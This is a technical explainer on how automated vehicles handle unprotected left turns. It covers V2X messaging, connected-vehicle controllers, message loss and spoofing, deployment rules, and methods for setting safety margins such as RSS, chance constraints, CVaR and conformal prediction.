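In the United States, the standard broadcast is the basic safety message. SAE's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2024) defines its format. The message contains the car's position, speed and heading, and whether the driver is braking. According to a 2014 NHTSA factsheet, cars can send up to ten messages a second over a range of about 300 m.

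An oncoming car at 15 m/s takes 20 s to cover 300 m, so that range is ample for a turn that lasts 4.4 s. The brake status may be the most useful part of the message, because an oncoming car's brake lights face away from the turning vehicle. Half a second after a driver starts to brake at 1 m/s², the car has slowed by only 0.5 m/s and is 12 cm behind where it would otherwise be. That change would be hard to detect with a camera from 75 m away, but the next message after the driver touches the pedal can already include the brake status.

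In *Reducing Fatalities in Road Crashes in Japan, Germany, and USA with V2X-Enhanced-ADAS*, Feifel, Erdem and colleagues at the car parts supplier Continental suggest a similar use of messages for slow cars. In 40% of the crashes they examined between crossing vehicles, the vehicle that caused the crash was travelling below 20 km/h. Driver assistance systems may ignore cars this slow to avoid false alarms. If the slow car transmitted data from its pedals and wheel sensors, other vehicles could detect sooner that it was pulling out. The vehicles in these crashes came from the left or right, but an automated vehicle going straight has much the same difficulty with an oncoming driver who creeps forward before turning.

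All these data describe what the driver has already done. Engineers distinguish four levels of cooperation, and a human-driven car can fully take part only in the first.

| Level | Example at a left turn | What a human-driven car can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing status | The through car broadcasts its position, speed and braking | All of it, automatically |
| Sharing intent | The through car broadcasts that it will go straight and hold 15 m/s | A turn signal or planned route, but no decision the driver has yet to make |
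| Seeking agreement | The turning vehicle sends a request to go first, and the through car accepts | An answer, if the driver notices the request in time |
| Following instructions | A roadside controller orders the through car to let the turning vehicle cross | Compliance, if the driver obeys |

Two automated vehicles could agree on who goes first, which would avoid the problem of two stable equilibria. A human driver may not have decided whether to yield. A car travelling at 15 m/s will broadcast that speed and no braking until the driver brakes, whether or not the driver is considering yielding. The automated vehicle therefore still has to infer the driver's intent from the car's motion, although the messages give it better measurements of that motion.

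A turn signal is the closest thing to a broadcast of the driver's intention, but many drivers don't use it. Route Fifty's *The drive toward vehicle communications picks up speed* (2014) reports that this limited Left Turn Assist, a radio-based warning that NHTSA studied, because the warning worked only if the turning driver had signalled.

Traffic lights are easier to predict, because a controller with a fixed schedule can broadcast the time of its next change. An automated vehicle can then plan for a yellow light that will begin in 3 s, although it still can't predict with certainty which oncoming drivers will stop.

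Track tests of radio warnings on trucks showed a related timing problem. In *Commercial Connected-Vehicle Test Procedure Development and Test Results*, Howe, Xu and colleagues (2016) found that the prototype equipment tracked possible threats at junctions but gave its warnings very early, which prevented a full evaluation of some of the tests. Many early warnings will be needless, because either driver still has time to resolve the conflict as they normally would.

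### Turning in front of a connected car

In the 2020 conference paper *Safe Decision and Control of Connected Automated Vehicles*, Oh, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Ford describe a controller they designed for an automated vehicle that turns left in front of a human-driven car equipped with a radio.

Six numbers describe the encounter: the oncoming car's distance and speed, and the automated vehicle's two position coordinates, heading and speed. To make the safety calculation fast, Oh and colleagues replace these with three variables: the automated vehicle's distance along its path, its speed, and time. Distance can replace the coordinates and heading because the automated vehicle follows a planned path. The oncoming car is represented only by the times when its front bumper reaches the conflict zone and its rear bumper leaves. A conflict is then a box in the three-dimensional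 space of distance, speed and time, and the automated vehicle's trajectory has to miss it.

If the oncoming car's front bumper is d metres from the conflict zone, and the car has speed v and acceleration a, it arrives after

T = (−v + √(v² + 2ad)) / a

seconds, or d/v if it holds its speed. The controller subtracts T from the time at which the automated vehicle's rear will leave the zone. Oh and colleagues call the result the time of share, and the turn is safe while it is negative. In the worked example it is 4.4 − 5.0 = −0.6 s.

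The controller assumes that the human driver will keep the current acceleration through the junction and will not react to the turning vehicle. It assumes the worst case, maximum acceleration, only when messages stop arriving.

The controller repeats the calculation during the turn. If the time of share becomes positive, the automated vehicle first holds its speed, in case the conflict disappears. If the conflict remains at the commit point, the vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² to stop short of the conflict zone. Oh and colleagues set that point cautiously by assuming that the vehicle keeps accelerating at 5 m/s² during the half second before its brakes respond. With these values, a vehicle moving at 3 m/s must begin an emergency stop 4.0 m before the zone. It would need more room on a wet road, where few cars can brake at 8 m/s².

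They tested the design in simulation. In every run the oncoming car started 40 m from the conflict zone and held its speed.

| Oncoming car's speed and arrival | Messages | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 m/s, arrives after 3.2 s | All received | Conflict without the safety check; with it, the vehicle waits |
| 11.5 m/s, arrives after 3.5 s | None from 0.9 to 1.2 s | The vehicle holds its speed, then completes the turn |
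| 11.5 m/s, arrives after 3.5 s | None from 0.9 to 1.5 s | Emergency stop short of the conflict zone |

The first run shows why the check has to account for the vehicle's own imperfections. The planned turn was fast enough, but the vehicle responded to its commands half a second late and was still in the zone when the other car arrived. A planner that ignored this delay would have approved the turn.

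In the other two runs, at ten messages a second, losing about three more messages changed the outcome from a completed turn to an emergency stop. If the human driver's limit is also 5 m/s², assuming the worst moves the predicted arrival from 3.5 s to about 2.7 s as soon as the messages stop.

The design handles delay and lost messages sensibly, but it accepts very small safety margins. The vehicle could not clear the zone within 3.2 s, so if the other car arrives after 3.5 s, the margin is less than 0.3 s. The test requires only that the time of share be negative and sets no minimum margin. The simulated drivers also never changed speed. If the oncoming driver accelerated at 3 m/s² from 1.5 s onwards, when the automated vehicle can no longer stop short of the zone, the oncoming car would arrive after 3.1 s and the two would be in conflict. The automated vehicle would learn of the acceleration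 promptly, but too late to call off the turn.

Oh and colleagues based the decision to start turning on human driving. They had two people turn left on a test track in front of a car approaching at various constant speeds, and for each driver fitted a line separating the gaps accepted from the gaps refused. The two lines differed a great deal, and the simulations used the line from the driver who was a racing driver.

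### The driver behind

An automated vehicle that waits for a long gap also holds up the traffic behind it. In Khan and Chowdhury (2019), *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections*, the vehicle turns left on a permissive green and shares its lane with an aggressive driver who wants to go straight, cannot change lanes and brakes hard only at the last moment.

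The automated vehicle watches this driver through a rear camera and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that they are aggressive, starting from 50%. Strong acceleration and a headway of about 1 s raise the estimate, while slowing down and a headway of 2 s lower it. A roadside camera measures the oncoming traffic, and a roadside unit predicts when each car will arrive and sends the gaps to the automated vehicle by radio. The vehicle then adjusts its approach speed to reach the junction at the same time as a suitable gap.

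Arriving on time for a gap helps because a rolling vehicle crosses faster than one that starts from rest. Khan and Chowdhury let the vehicle reach the stop line at up to 2.5 m/s. In the worked example, entering at that speed would cut the time to cover 15 m from 3.9 s to 2.8 s.

The roadside unit assumes that oncoming cars will hold their speed. Khan and Chowdhury acknowledge that this assumption is often wrong near a junction, so the automated vehicle checks the gap again with its own cameras before turning and waits if the gap is gone.

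The simulation used a junction in Clemson, South Carolina, with 30 runs at each of three levels of oncoming traffic. The table gives travel times relative to those of an automated vehicle that also tried to minimise its travel time but had no radio.

| Oncoming cars per hour per lane | Fewer abrupt stops by the driver behind | Shorter travel time for the driver behind | Shorter travel time for the automated vehicle |
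|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 27% | 58% | 51% |
| 800 | 20% | 52% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 62% | 57% |

The time savings are large, but the comparison can't show what produced them. Unlike the comparison vehicles, the connected vehicle had advance information about gaps, could exceed the speed limit by 5 mph to catch one, and took account of the driver behind. That driver was always aggressive, so the runs did not test whether the vehicle could recognise a patient one. The braking results are uncertain because the numbers are small. If the driver behind braked abruptly in every comparison run, 27% and 20% correspond to eight and six fewer stops in 30 runs.

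A more serious concern is that some of the time saved may have come from reducing the oncoming drivers' safety margin. Khan and Chowdhury chose small buffers around the turning vehicle's path, 0.6 m on one side and 1.8 m on the other, because small buffers leave more usable gaps. At the 30 mph limit, a car covers 1.8 m in 0.13 s. Their paper reports travel times and abrupt braking behind the automated vehicle, but not how close it came to oncoming cars.

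### Cars the turning vehicle cannot see

Roadside cameras are most valuable when something hides the oncoming lane. In German crash records analysed by Feifel and colleagues, fixed objects such as buildings and parked vehicles hid 32% of crossing cars from the other vehicle 2 s before the collision. The records did not count moving traffic as an obstruction, so the real share was higher. The figure is only a rough guide for left turns, because the usual obstruction there is a queue of oncoming cars waiting to turn left.

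The hidden car can broadcast its own status if it has a radio; otherwise, a roadside unit or another car that detects it can broadcast its position and speed. This is called shared perception, and the US format for it is the sensor data sharing message. The car blocking the view may be best placed to detect the hidden car. When it is waiting to turn left from the opposite direction, it is right beside the through lane, and rear-facing sensors could detect traffic coming up from behind.

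Feifel and colleagues assume a 60% chance that another vehicle is present and detects the hidden car. If 30% of vehicles have radios, an automated vehicle with a radio has a 30% chance of receiving a message from the hidden car itself and an 18% chance (0.3 × 0.6) of receiving one about it from another vehicle. If the two are independent, the chance of receiving at least one message is 43%. At a quiet junction, though, there may be no other vehicle to detect the hidden car.

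Roadside units can cover a larger share of encounters than of junctions, since cities would presumably equip the busiest junctions first. In the early years of the Continental model, a junction with a unit handles 3.5 times as many encounters as an average one. With units at 10% of junctions, a connected vehicle would have roadside help in 35% of its encounters.

A roadside sensor that is working and covers the whole approach can also report that the lane is empty for the next 100 m, which individual messages cannot do, however many there are. To be useful for a left turn, the report has to include the stretch of road the sensor covers, because a list of detected cars does not distinguish an empty lane from one the sensor doesn't cover. Without such a report, the turning vehicle has to leave a margin for a car it cannot detect.

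The evidence for shared perception at left turns still comes mostly from modelling. Feifel and colleagues calculated their communication rates from assumed equipment rates, and the Clemson study used a simulated roadside camera with a perfect radio link.

### Late, lost and false messages

If a message arrives 0.1 s late, a car travelling at 15 m/s appears 1.5 m behind its true position. For an approaching car, this error is always in the dangerous direction, because the car is closer than it appears. In the worked example, the delay would use up 0.1 s of the 0.6 s to spare.

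If the message includes the time of measurement, the receiver can correct for the delay by moving the car's reported position forward at its reported speed. Errors then arise only if the car has changed speed since the measurement, and the main danger is the outdated speed rather than the error in position. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and its driver starts to accelerate at 2 m/s² just after a measurement at 75 m. The corrected position is wrong by 1 cm after 0.1 s and by 1 m after a full second. At that point the automated vehicle predicts that the car is 60 m away and will arrive in 4.0 s. In fact the car is 59 m away at 17 m/s and will arrive in less than 3.5 s, even if the driver stops accelerating.

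Computing time adds to the delay. *Crash and injury prevention estimates for intersection driver assistance systems* simulated automatic braking with different processing times. When both cars had the system and a queue blocked the view, each extra 125 ms of processing reduced the share of crashes avoided by 2 to 11 percentage points.

Messages can also fail to arrive. If one in ten were lost at random, about one message in a thousand would begin a run of three losses. Real losses probably come in longer runs, because a truck that blocks one message will usually block the next. NHTSA promotes the radio's ability to reach around corners and through other vehicles, while Khan and Chowdhury note that signals at these frequencies weaken considerably without a clear line of sight. Both are right, but the weakening means that reception is worst when the turning vehicle most needs the messages.

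A position error of 1.5 m along the road has the same effect as an uncorrected delay of 0.1 s. A sideways error of 2 or 3 m can make a through car appear to be in the neighbouring turn lane and about to leave the automated vehicle's path.

False messages may come from an attacker or a faulty device. In the US design, a central body issues digital certificates to radios and can revoke them, so a receiver can reject messages from unknown senders. A certificate does not guarantee that the contents are true, because a genuine radio connected to a faulty position sensor will send wrong positions with a valid certificate.

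| Problem | Safe fallback for the turning vehicle before the commit point |
|---|---|
| Late message | Correct the position for its age, and allow for a speed change since it was sent |
| Lost messages | Assume the other driver is accelerating; do not start, or stop short of the conflict zone |
| Position error | Use the nearest position and the most dangerous lane that the error allows |
| False message | Let a message cancel a turn, but require other evidence before starting one |

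These fallbacks no longer apply after the commit point.

The last rule protects against a false report that an oncoming car is braking or far away. An attacker could still invent an approaching car and make the automated vehicle wait, which is a nuisance but seldom dangerous. The rule works less well for an automated vehicle going straight, because a false report of a car turning across its path could make it brake hard in front of following traffic. If its own sensors have a clear view, it would do better to slow gently at first and brake hard only once they confirm the threat.

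### How many cars need a radio

If 30% of cars have radios, a vehicle with a radio can receive messages from 30% of oncoming cars. Both cars have radios in only 9% of random pairs (0.3 × 0.3). The 30% figure matters to the owner of a connected automated vehicle, and the 9% figure matters to anyone estimating the benefit for traffic as a whole.

When few cars transmit, receiving no message is weak evidence that the road is clear. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a queue hides an oncoming car, and that 30% of cars transmit. If a car is hidden, there is a 70% chance that it isn't transmitting. Receiving no message therefore lowers the probability that a car is there only from 20% to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.80), or 15%.

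| Share of cars with radios | Oncoming cars a connected vehicle hears | Random pairs that can exchange messages | Chance of a hidden car after silence, if 20% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 18% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 15% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 2% |

The table assumes perfect reception. Even with 90% of cars equipped, a hidden car would be in the way in one of every 40 turns made when no message is received. That is far too often for a vehicle to turn only because it has received no message. A message from an oncoming car is useful at any equipment share, because one message is enough to show that the gap is not clear.

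### How many crashes messages could prevent

The best-known benefit estimate comes from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2014), which announced that two radio-based warnings could prevent up to 592,000 crashes and save 1,083 lives a year. Left Turn Assist warns a driver not to turn in front of an oncoming car. The other, Intersection Movement Assist, warns about crossing traffic at junctions, so only part of the total comes from left turns.

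The 592,000 figure was the top of a wide range. The underlying report estimated that 25,000 to 592,000 crashes and 49 to 1,083 deaths would be prevented a year, according to Gardner Business Media's *NHTSA Outlines Progress Hurdles for Connected Car Rules*. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2014), the notice that accompanied the report, NHTSA called its estimate "very preliminary". The upper figure also assumes that every car has a radio. If only 30% did, 9% of pairs of cars could communicate, and the upper figure would fall to about 53,000 crashes.

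The reconstruction of 501 left-turn crashes gives a more detailed estimate, but only for systems that rely on on-board sensors alone. The ranges depend on how early the system reacts, how long it takes to compute and whether a queue blocks the view.

| Cars with the system | Crashes avoided by a warning | Crashes avoided by automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two | 0–26% | 18–73% |
| Both | 0–32% | 36–84% |

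Warnings do poorly because drivers need time to react. The earliest warning in these simulations came when the car was 3.0 s from the point where the paths crossed, and the slowest simulated drivers took 3.2 s to respond. An automated vehicle can brake without waiting for a driver, so the right-hand column is more relevant to it.

The study also gives some idea of what radio could add. With one equipped car, the best warning system avoided 26% of crashes when the view was clear but only 10% when a queue blocked it. For automatic braking, the share of crashes avoided fell by a similar amount, 14 percentage points. A reliable message from the hidden car could in principle recover most of these losses. That gain would be worthwhile but much smaller than the benefit of automatic braking itself.

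These results seem to contradict the US government's claim that radio warnings could prevent more than half of the relevant crashes. However, the simulated system could detect a threat only once the turning car had begun to turn, whereas Left Turn Assist is meant to stop the driver from starting the turn. An earlier warning could prevent more crashes if drivers used their turn signals and heeded the warning.

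In a more recent and still higher estimate, Feifel and colleagues calculate that on-board systems and radio together would "address" 88% of crashes between vehicles 15 years after the mass introduction of V2X. They count a crash as addressed by radio if the information was available, whether or not a safety system would have used it successfully. They also assume that every car has driver assistance, which on its own prevents about half of these crashes. Radio would then have to address 76% of the rest. The calculation is a reasonable estimate of how often a message could arrive, but a poor guide to how many left-turn crashes would be prevented.

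### Rules and deployment

A radio is of little use to a buyer when few other cars have one. NHTSA argued in 2014 that no manufacturer would therefore have enough reason to go first, and that only a mandate could solve the problem. It estimated an initial cost of roughly $350 a vehicle. In January 2017 it proposed to require radios in all new light vehicles.

The proposal relied on dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi. Some carmakers and suppliers came to prefer cellular V2X (C-V2X), which uses mobile phone technology but can send messages between cars without a mast. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages civilian radio spectrum in the United States, gave 45 of the 75 MHz reserved for transport to unlicensed devices and decided that C-V2X should take over the rest. NHTSA withdrew its proposal in the Federal Register (2023), citing both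 developments. It still saw "tremendous promise" in the technology, but wanted significant analysis before deciding whether any standard was appropriate.

The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) allows roadside units to use DSRC until December 14, 2026, the deadline for switching to C-V2X, and has barred new DSRC units since February 2025. These rules permit C-V2X but don't require any car to have it. NHTSA based all its expectations for the 2017 proposal on DSRC, so its estimates need to be checked for C-V2X, especially for how well signals get past a queue of cars.

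Europe uses the cooperative awareness message in place of the basic safety message, and the collective perception message in place of the sensor data sharing message. China has its own basic safety message, which is covered in the *Specification of Chinese Vehicle-2-X Message* from AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardises car software. The specification also covers messages from roadside units and traffic signals. Feifel and colleagues note that the US and European formats work with either kind of radio.

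The older radio, DSRC, was never widely deployed in the United States, although around 3,000 vehicles took part in a year-long test in Ann Arbor, Michigan. In February 2025 the FCC counted only 124 active licensees for such systems and described two decades of DSRC deployment as "extremely sparse". A licence can cover many roadside units, and the count does not include cars, so it does not show what share of intersections or vehicles are equipped. But it suggests that an automated vehicle turning left in most American cities will seldom have a roadside unit to rely on.

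## Setting the safety margin

At a junction without a roadside unit, an automated vehicle has to decide from its own measurements how much room to leave in case an oncoming driver does something unexpected. Shinde and colleagues write the rule for an unprotected left turn as one inequality, which requires the oncoming vehicle to be at least τ seconds from a collision. Choosing τ is hard because the turning vehicle may still be in the conflict zone when the other car arrives if τ is too small, but will hold up traffic behind it if τ is too large.

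### Building the required gap

The required gap has four parts: the clearing time C, the spare time s, an allowance for what the other driver may do, and an allowance for sensing error. If the through car travels at speed v and may accelerate at a, it can cover v(C + s) + ½a(C + s)² metres before the turn is over and the spare time has run out. The turning vehicle needs the car to be at least that far away, plus e, the most by which its sensors may overestimate the distance:

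D = v(C + s) + ½a(C + s)² + e

Dividing D by the through car's current speed gives the required gap as a time to arrival. In the worked example, the clearing time is 4.4 s and the through car travels at 15 m/s. The table includes a margin of 1 s. Its last column also allows for the sensors overestimating the distance by 1.5 m and underestimating the speed by 0.5 m/s.

| What the through driver may do | Distance needed | Required gap | With sensing error |
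|---|---|---|---|
| Hold 15 m/s | 81 m | 5.4 s | 5.7 s |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² up to 20 m/s | 101 m | 6.7 s | 6.9 s |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² without limit | 109 m | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |

The allowance for the other driver is by far the largest addition, at up to 1.9 s. Without a cap on speed, the through driver would reach 93 km/h by the end, on a road where traffic was moving at 54 km/h. A cap of 20 m/s (72 km/h) is more realistic and shortens the allowance by about half a second.

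The spare second allows for the turning vehicle itself performing worse than planned. If it accelerated from rest at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², perhaps because the road was wet, it would use up 0.6 s of that second. Oh and colleagues' controller required no spare time.

### What caution costs

A vehicle that requires a longer gap has to wait longer for one. If oncoming cars arrive at random at q per second, a gap exceeds T seconds with probability e^(−qT). The vehicle therefore rejects an average of e^(qT) − 1 gaps before it finds one long enough, and each rejected gap lasts 1/q − T/(e^(qT) − 1) seconds on average. Multiplying the two gives the mean wait:

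W = (e^(qT) − 1)/q − T

| Required gap | Mean wait at 600 oncoming cars an hour | Mean wait at 1,200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 s | 3.3 s | 9.6 s |
| 6.7 s | 5.7 s | 18.7 s |
| 7.3 s | about 7 s | 23.9 s |

(The waits are calculated from unrounded gaps.) Because T is in the exponent, the same increase in T lengthens the wait much more in heavy traffic. Raising T from 5.4 s to 7.3 s adds less than 4 s at 600 cars an hour but more than 14 s at 1,200. The formula leaves out pedestrians and traffic signals. At a permissive green, oncoming cars come in bunches, and a cautious vehicle may not find a long enough gap before the light turns yellow.

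Human drivers would take most of the gaps that such a vehicle refuses. On the illustrative acceptance curve, with a critical gap of 5 s, 93% of drivers accept a gap of 6.7 s and 97% accept one of 7.3 s. Mcity describes online videos in which automated vehicles give up gaps that a typical driver would consider safe, or start to turn and then brake hard. It asks whether an automated vehicle should leave at least 2 s or 5 s, and whether people would find one that requires 10 s too timid, but it does not settle on a number.

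Mcity proposes copying human drivers. Its researchers used a traffic camera in Jackson, Wyoming, to collect more than 5,000 gaps that drivers accepted or refused on a flashing yellow signal, about 2,000 of them on snowy days. Distance distinguished accepted from refused gaps with 89.8% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for time, and snow made no noticeable difference. Both findings are reasons not to copy people too closely. A vehicle that judged gaps by distance would turn more readily in front of faster cars, as the participants in the simulator experiments did. A vehicle that required the same gap on snow as on dry road would have a smaller margin if its wheels slipped.

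Mcity also suspects that overly cautious driving by automated vehicles causes crashes. Companies testing automated vehicles in California reported 105 crashes in 2.85 million miles in 2019, or one per 27,000 miles. Most were minor crashes in which a human driver hit the automated vehicle from behind or scraped its side. This rate is not comparable to the human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, because human drivers seldom report minor crashes to the police. The rear-end collisions are better evidence than the crash rates that following drivers did not expect the automated vehicle to stop, but they do not show how many of those stops were at left turns.

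Driving software that is cautious on average can still collide. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in 273 unprotected left turns. Of the collision-free runs, 92% fell in the most cautious category for time to collision, but the system collided in seven runs and failed the test. Those seven runs began with the vehicles 0.4 to 1.1 s from a collision, too late for a rule for choosing gaps to help much.

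### Reasonable worst cases

One way to set the allowance for the other driver is to assume the worst that a reasonable driver would do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed this idea at the driver-assistance company Mobileye as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They translated the legal duty of care, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into distances and accelerations.

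RSS does not require the turning vehicle to be clear before the through car arrives. A vehicle without priority may enter the junction if the car with priority can still stop in time. The distance that car needs is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b)

Here ρ is the driver's response time, a is the highest acceleration during that time, and b is the weakest braking afterwards. For a through car at 15 m/s whose driver responds within 1 s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² before responding, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, the distance is 52 m. That is a gap of 3.5 s, shorter than the 4.4 s the turn takes, so the through driver would have to brake.

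Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if everyone follows the rules, nobody collides. They show that a collision can only follow a dangerous situation, and that the prescribed response to each dangerous situation ends it before the cars touch. If someone breaks the rules, a vehicle that follows them may still be in a crash, but it will not have caused it.

The response time, ρ, is the weak assumption at a left turn. About one in six simulator drivers took longer than 3.2 s to respond. Setting ρ to 3.2 s and leaving the other values unchanged increases the distance to 115 m, or 7.7 s. The shorter distance protects the turning vehicle only if the through driver is paying attention.

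RSS also covers an automated vehicle going straight. The vehicle may assume that a car waiting to turn will stay put, and drive past it normally. If the car pulls out while the automated vehicle can still stop, the automated vehicle must brake, even though it has priority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state this rule as "right of way is given, not taken". If the car pulls out too late for the automated vehicle to stop, the turning driver is responsible for the crash, but the automated vehicle must still swerve or brake if doing so would avoid the collision without causing another.

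The model needs values for ρ, a and b, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose them. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, is a step in that direction. It defines a minimum set of assumptions about other road users, such as how they may accelerate or brake, that an automated vehicle's safety model has to consider.

*Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) points out that vehicles that conform to IEEE 2846 could still be unsafe when they meet. For example, one company's turning vehicle might assume that oncoming traffic brakes at 4 m/s² and so leave a gap of 52 m. But a heavily loaded automated truck that can brake at only 2.5 m/s² needs 60 m to stop from 15 m/s after a 1 s delay, even if it does not accelerate first. The paper proposes testing each vehicle separately against a common set of reference vehicles,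 chosen so that any two vehicles that pass are also safe together.

### Every position the car could reach

A reachable set contains every position a car could occupy at a given time, whatever its driver does within stated limits. Suppose the through driver may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². From 15 m/s, the distance x(t) that the car has covered after t seconds lies in the range

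15t − 4t² ≤ x(t) ≤ 15t + t²

until the car could have stopped, after which the lower end stays at 14 m. After 1 s, the range is 11 to 16 m. By the end of the 4.4 s turn, it has grown to 14 to 85 m. The conflict zone in the worked example is 75 m from the car, inside the range, so the vehicle may not turn. It needs the car to be at least 85 m away, a gap of 5.6 s before adding any time to spare.

If the set contains everything the driver can do, a plan that avoids it cannot lead to a collision. Unlike RSS, this calculation doesn't rely on the through driver to brake. It fails if the driver exceeds the limits or if the sensors miss the car.

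Engineers can also calculate backwards from a collision. *DualShield* (2026) treats the encounter as a game in which the human driver tries to cause a crash and the automated vehicle tries to avoid it. The solution gives a value V for each combination of relative position and speed. If V is zero or more, the vehicle can stay safe whatever the driver does, but if V is negative, the driver could force a collision. The calculation is slow, but engineers can do it in advance and store the results for the vehicle to look up.

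The backward method has the advantage of accounting for the vehicle's own ability to respond. Until it passes the commit point, the turning vehicle can stop if the oncoming car speeds up, so V may be positive even where the forward set already covers the conflict zone.

### Limits on the probability of a collision

Few through drivers accelerate at 2 m/s² towards a car that is turning in front of them. A planner can allow for this by limiting the probability of a collision instead of excluding every possible one. In *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025), the limit takes the usual form:

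P(no collision) ≥ 1 − ε

If the prediction error follows a normal distribution, this becomes a simple margin. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) gives the general formula for keeping a robot away from pedestrians. For a left turn, it reduces to

predicted arrival − C ≥ zσ

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted arrival time and z depends on ε. With σ at 0.5 s, a 1% limit has z = 2.33 and requires 1.2 s beyond the clearing time, for a gap of 5.5 s. A limit of one in a million has z = 4.75 and requires a gap of 6.7 s. Doubling σ doubles the margin, so a vehicle that predicts well can turn sooner at the same risk.

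The guarantee depends on accurate predicted probabilities, and a single normal curve poorly describes drivers who do one of two things. Suppose a car is 5.5 s away. 99% of drivers in this position roughly hold their speed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 s in arrival time, and 1% accelerate and arrive in 4.3 s, just before the zone is clear. The true probability of a conflict is about 1%, but a single normal curve with the same mean and spread gives 0.03%. The 2025 paper on multimodal uncertainty therefore uses a mixture of several normal curves, which can represent a small separate group of drivers who speed up, but this helps only if the trained predictor includes that group.

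It also matters whether ε applies to the whole turn or to each time step. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the probability separately at every time step. With a 0.1% limit and steps of 0.1 s, the 4.4 s turn has 44 steps, and the risk for the whole turn could be anything from 0.1% to 4.4%. It would be 0.1% if the same rare driver accounts for the risk at every step, and 4.4% if a different one does each time.

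*Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) compares such stepwise limits with a limit on the whole plan, which caps the expected number of violations summed over all steps. The whole-plan limit is conservative because an overlap that lasts five steps counts as five violations.

*Uncertainty Prediction-Based Left-Turning Trajectory Planning for Automated Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* (Yuan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies a risk limit directly to unprotected left turns. It adds collision risk as a third dimension to the usual plot of distance along the path against time. The planner chooses where and when to turn so that its path through this space stays below the permitted risk. In simulation, this made left turns safer and more comfortable. The result supports the planning method, but the simulation could not test whether the predicted risks match those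 on the road.

### Weighing the worst outcomes

A probability limit ignores how bad the bad outcomes are. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages the worst share β of outcomes:

CVaR = (1/β) ∫₀^β F⁻¹(u) du

F⁻¹(u) is the margin that a share u of outcomes fall below. Suppose a predictor generates 100 possible futures for an oncoming driver. In 95 of them the turning vehicle has 1.0 s to spare, in three it has 0.2 s, and in two the oncoming car arrives 0.5 s too early. A 5% limit on conflicts would allow the turn, because only 2% of the futures end in one. But the average margin in the worst 5% of futures is (3 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.5)/5 = −0.08 s, so a planner that requires this average to be positive would wait.

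*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) uses CVaR as a cautious substitute for a probability limit, since lowering CVaR reduces both how often the vehicle comes too close and by how much. A smaller share β makes the planner more cautious. When β is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as β shrinks, it approaches the single worst future. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (2025) tested a CVaR planner as the medium setting between one that considered average cost and one that considered only the costliest prediction.

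*Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) applies the measure to a vehicle that learns by trial and error. Only a few attempts at a junction end in a crash, and averaging over all attempts obscures these failures, so the vehicle learns to choose actions by their worst outcomes instead.

CVaR can only average futures that the predictor generates. If one driver in 1,000 accelerates hard and the predictor draws 100 futures at random, there is a 90% chance that none of them includes this behaviour. Chang and Ahmed (2026) object more generally, in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, that CVaR computed from predicted futures certifies nothing about what will actually happen.

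### Correcting the prediction with past errors

Chang and Ahmed's answer is conformal prediction, which sets the margin from the predictor's record of mistakes. The engineer first fixes the whole planning procedure and runs it on n recorded cases. In each case j, the error is

S_j = predicted margin − actual margin

so a positive error means that the prediction was too optimistic. The engineer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − η)⌉, where η is the failure rate they are willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. On the road, the vehicle subtracts this error, q̂, from every predicted margin. With 150 recorded cases and η = 10%, q̂ is the 136th smallest error. If it is 0.9 s and the vehicle predicts 1.5 s to spare, it can count on 0.6 s.

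In a new case, the actual margin will be at least as large as the corrected one with probability at least 1 − η. This holds even for a bad predictor, because its larger errors lead to a larger correction. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new case must come from the same mix of situations as the recorded ones, so that it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

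Chang and Ahmed tested the method on 300 drives in Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore from the nuPlan collection. They used half the drives to set the correction and the other half to check it. They measured the margin as the smallest distance between the vehicle and any other road user over the next 4 s.

| Predicted margin based on | Accepted failure rate | Correction | Plans certified as collision-free | Actual margin at least as large as the corrected one |
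|---|---|---|---|---|
| One predicted future | 10% | 1.43 m | 68.7% | 93.3% |
| CVaR, worst 10% of futures | 10% | 0.03 m | 87.3% | 96.7% |
| One predicted future | 5% | 3.66 m | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| CVaR, worst 10% of futures | 5% | 0.24 m | 84.0% | 97.3% |

The guarantee held in every row. CVaR made the corrected margin far more useful, since a prediction that already allows for bad outcomes needs little further correction. Combining the two methods addresses the objection to each one alone, because CVaR supplies a cautious prediction and the recorded errors show whether it is cautious enough.

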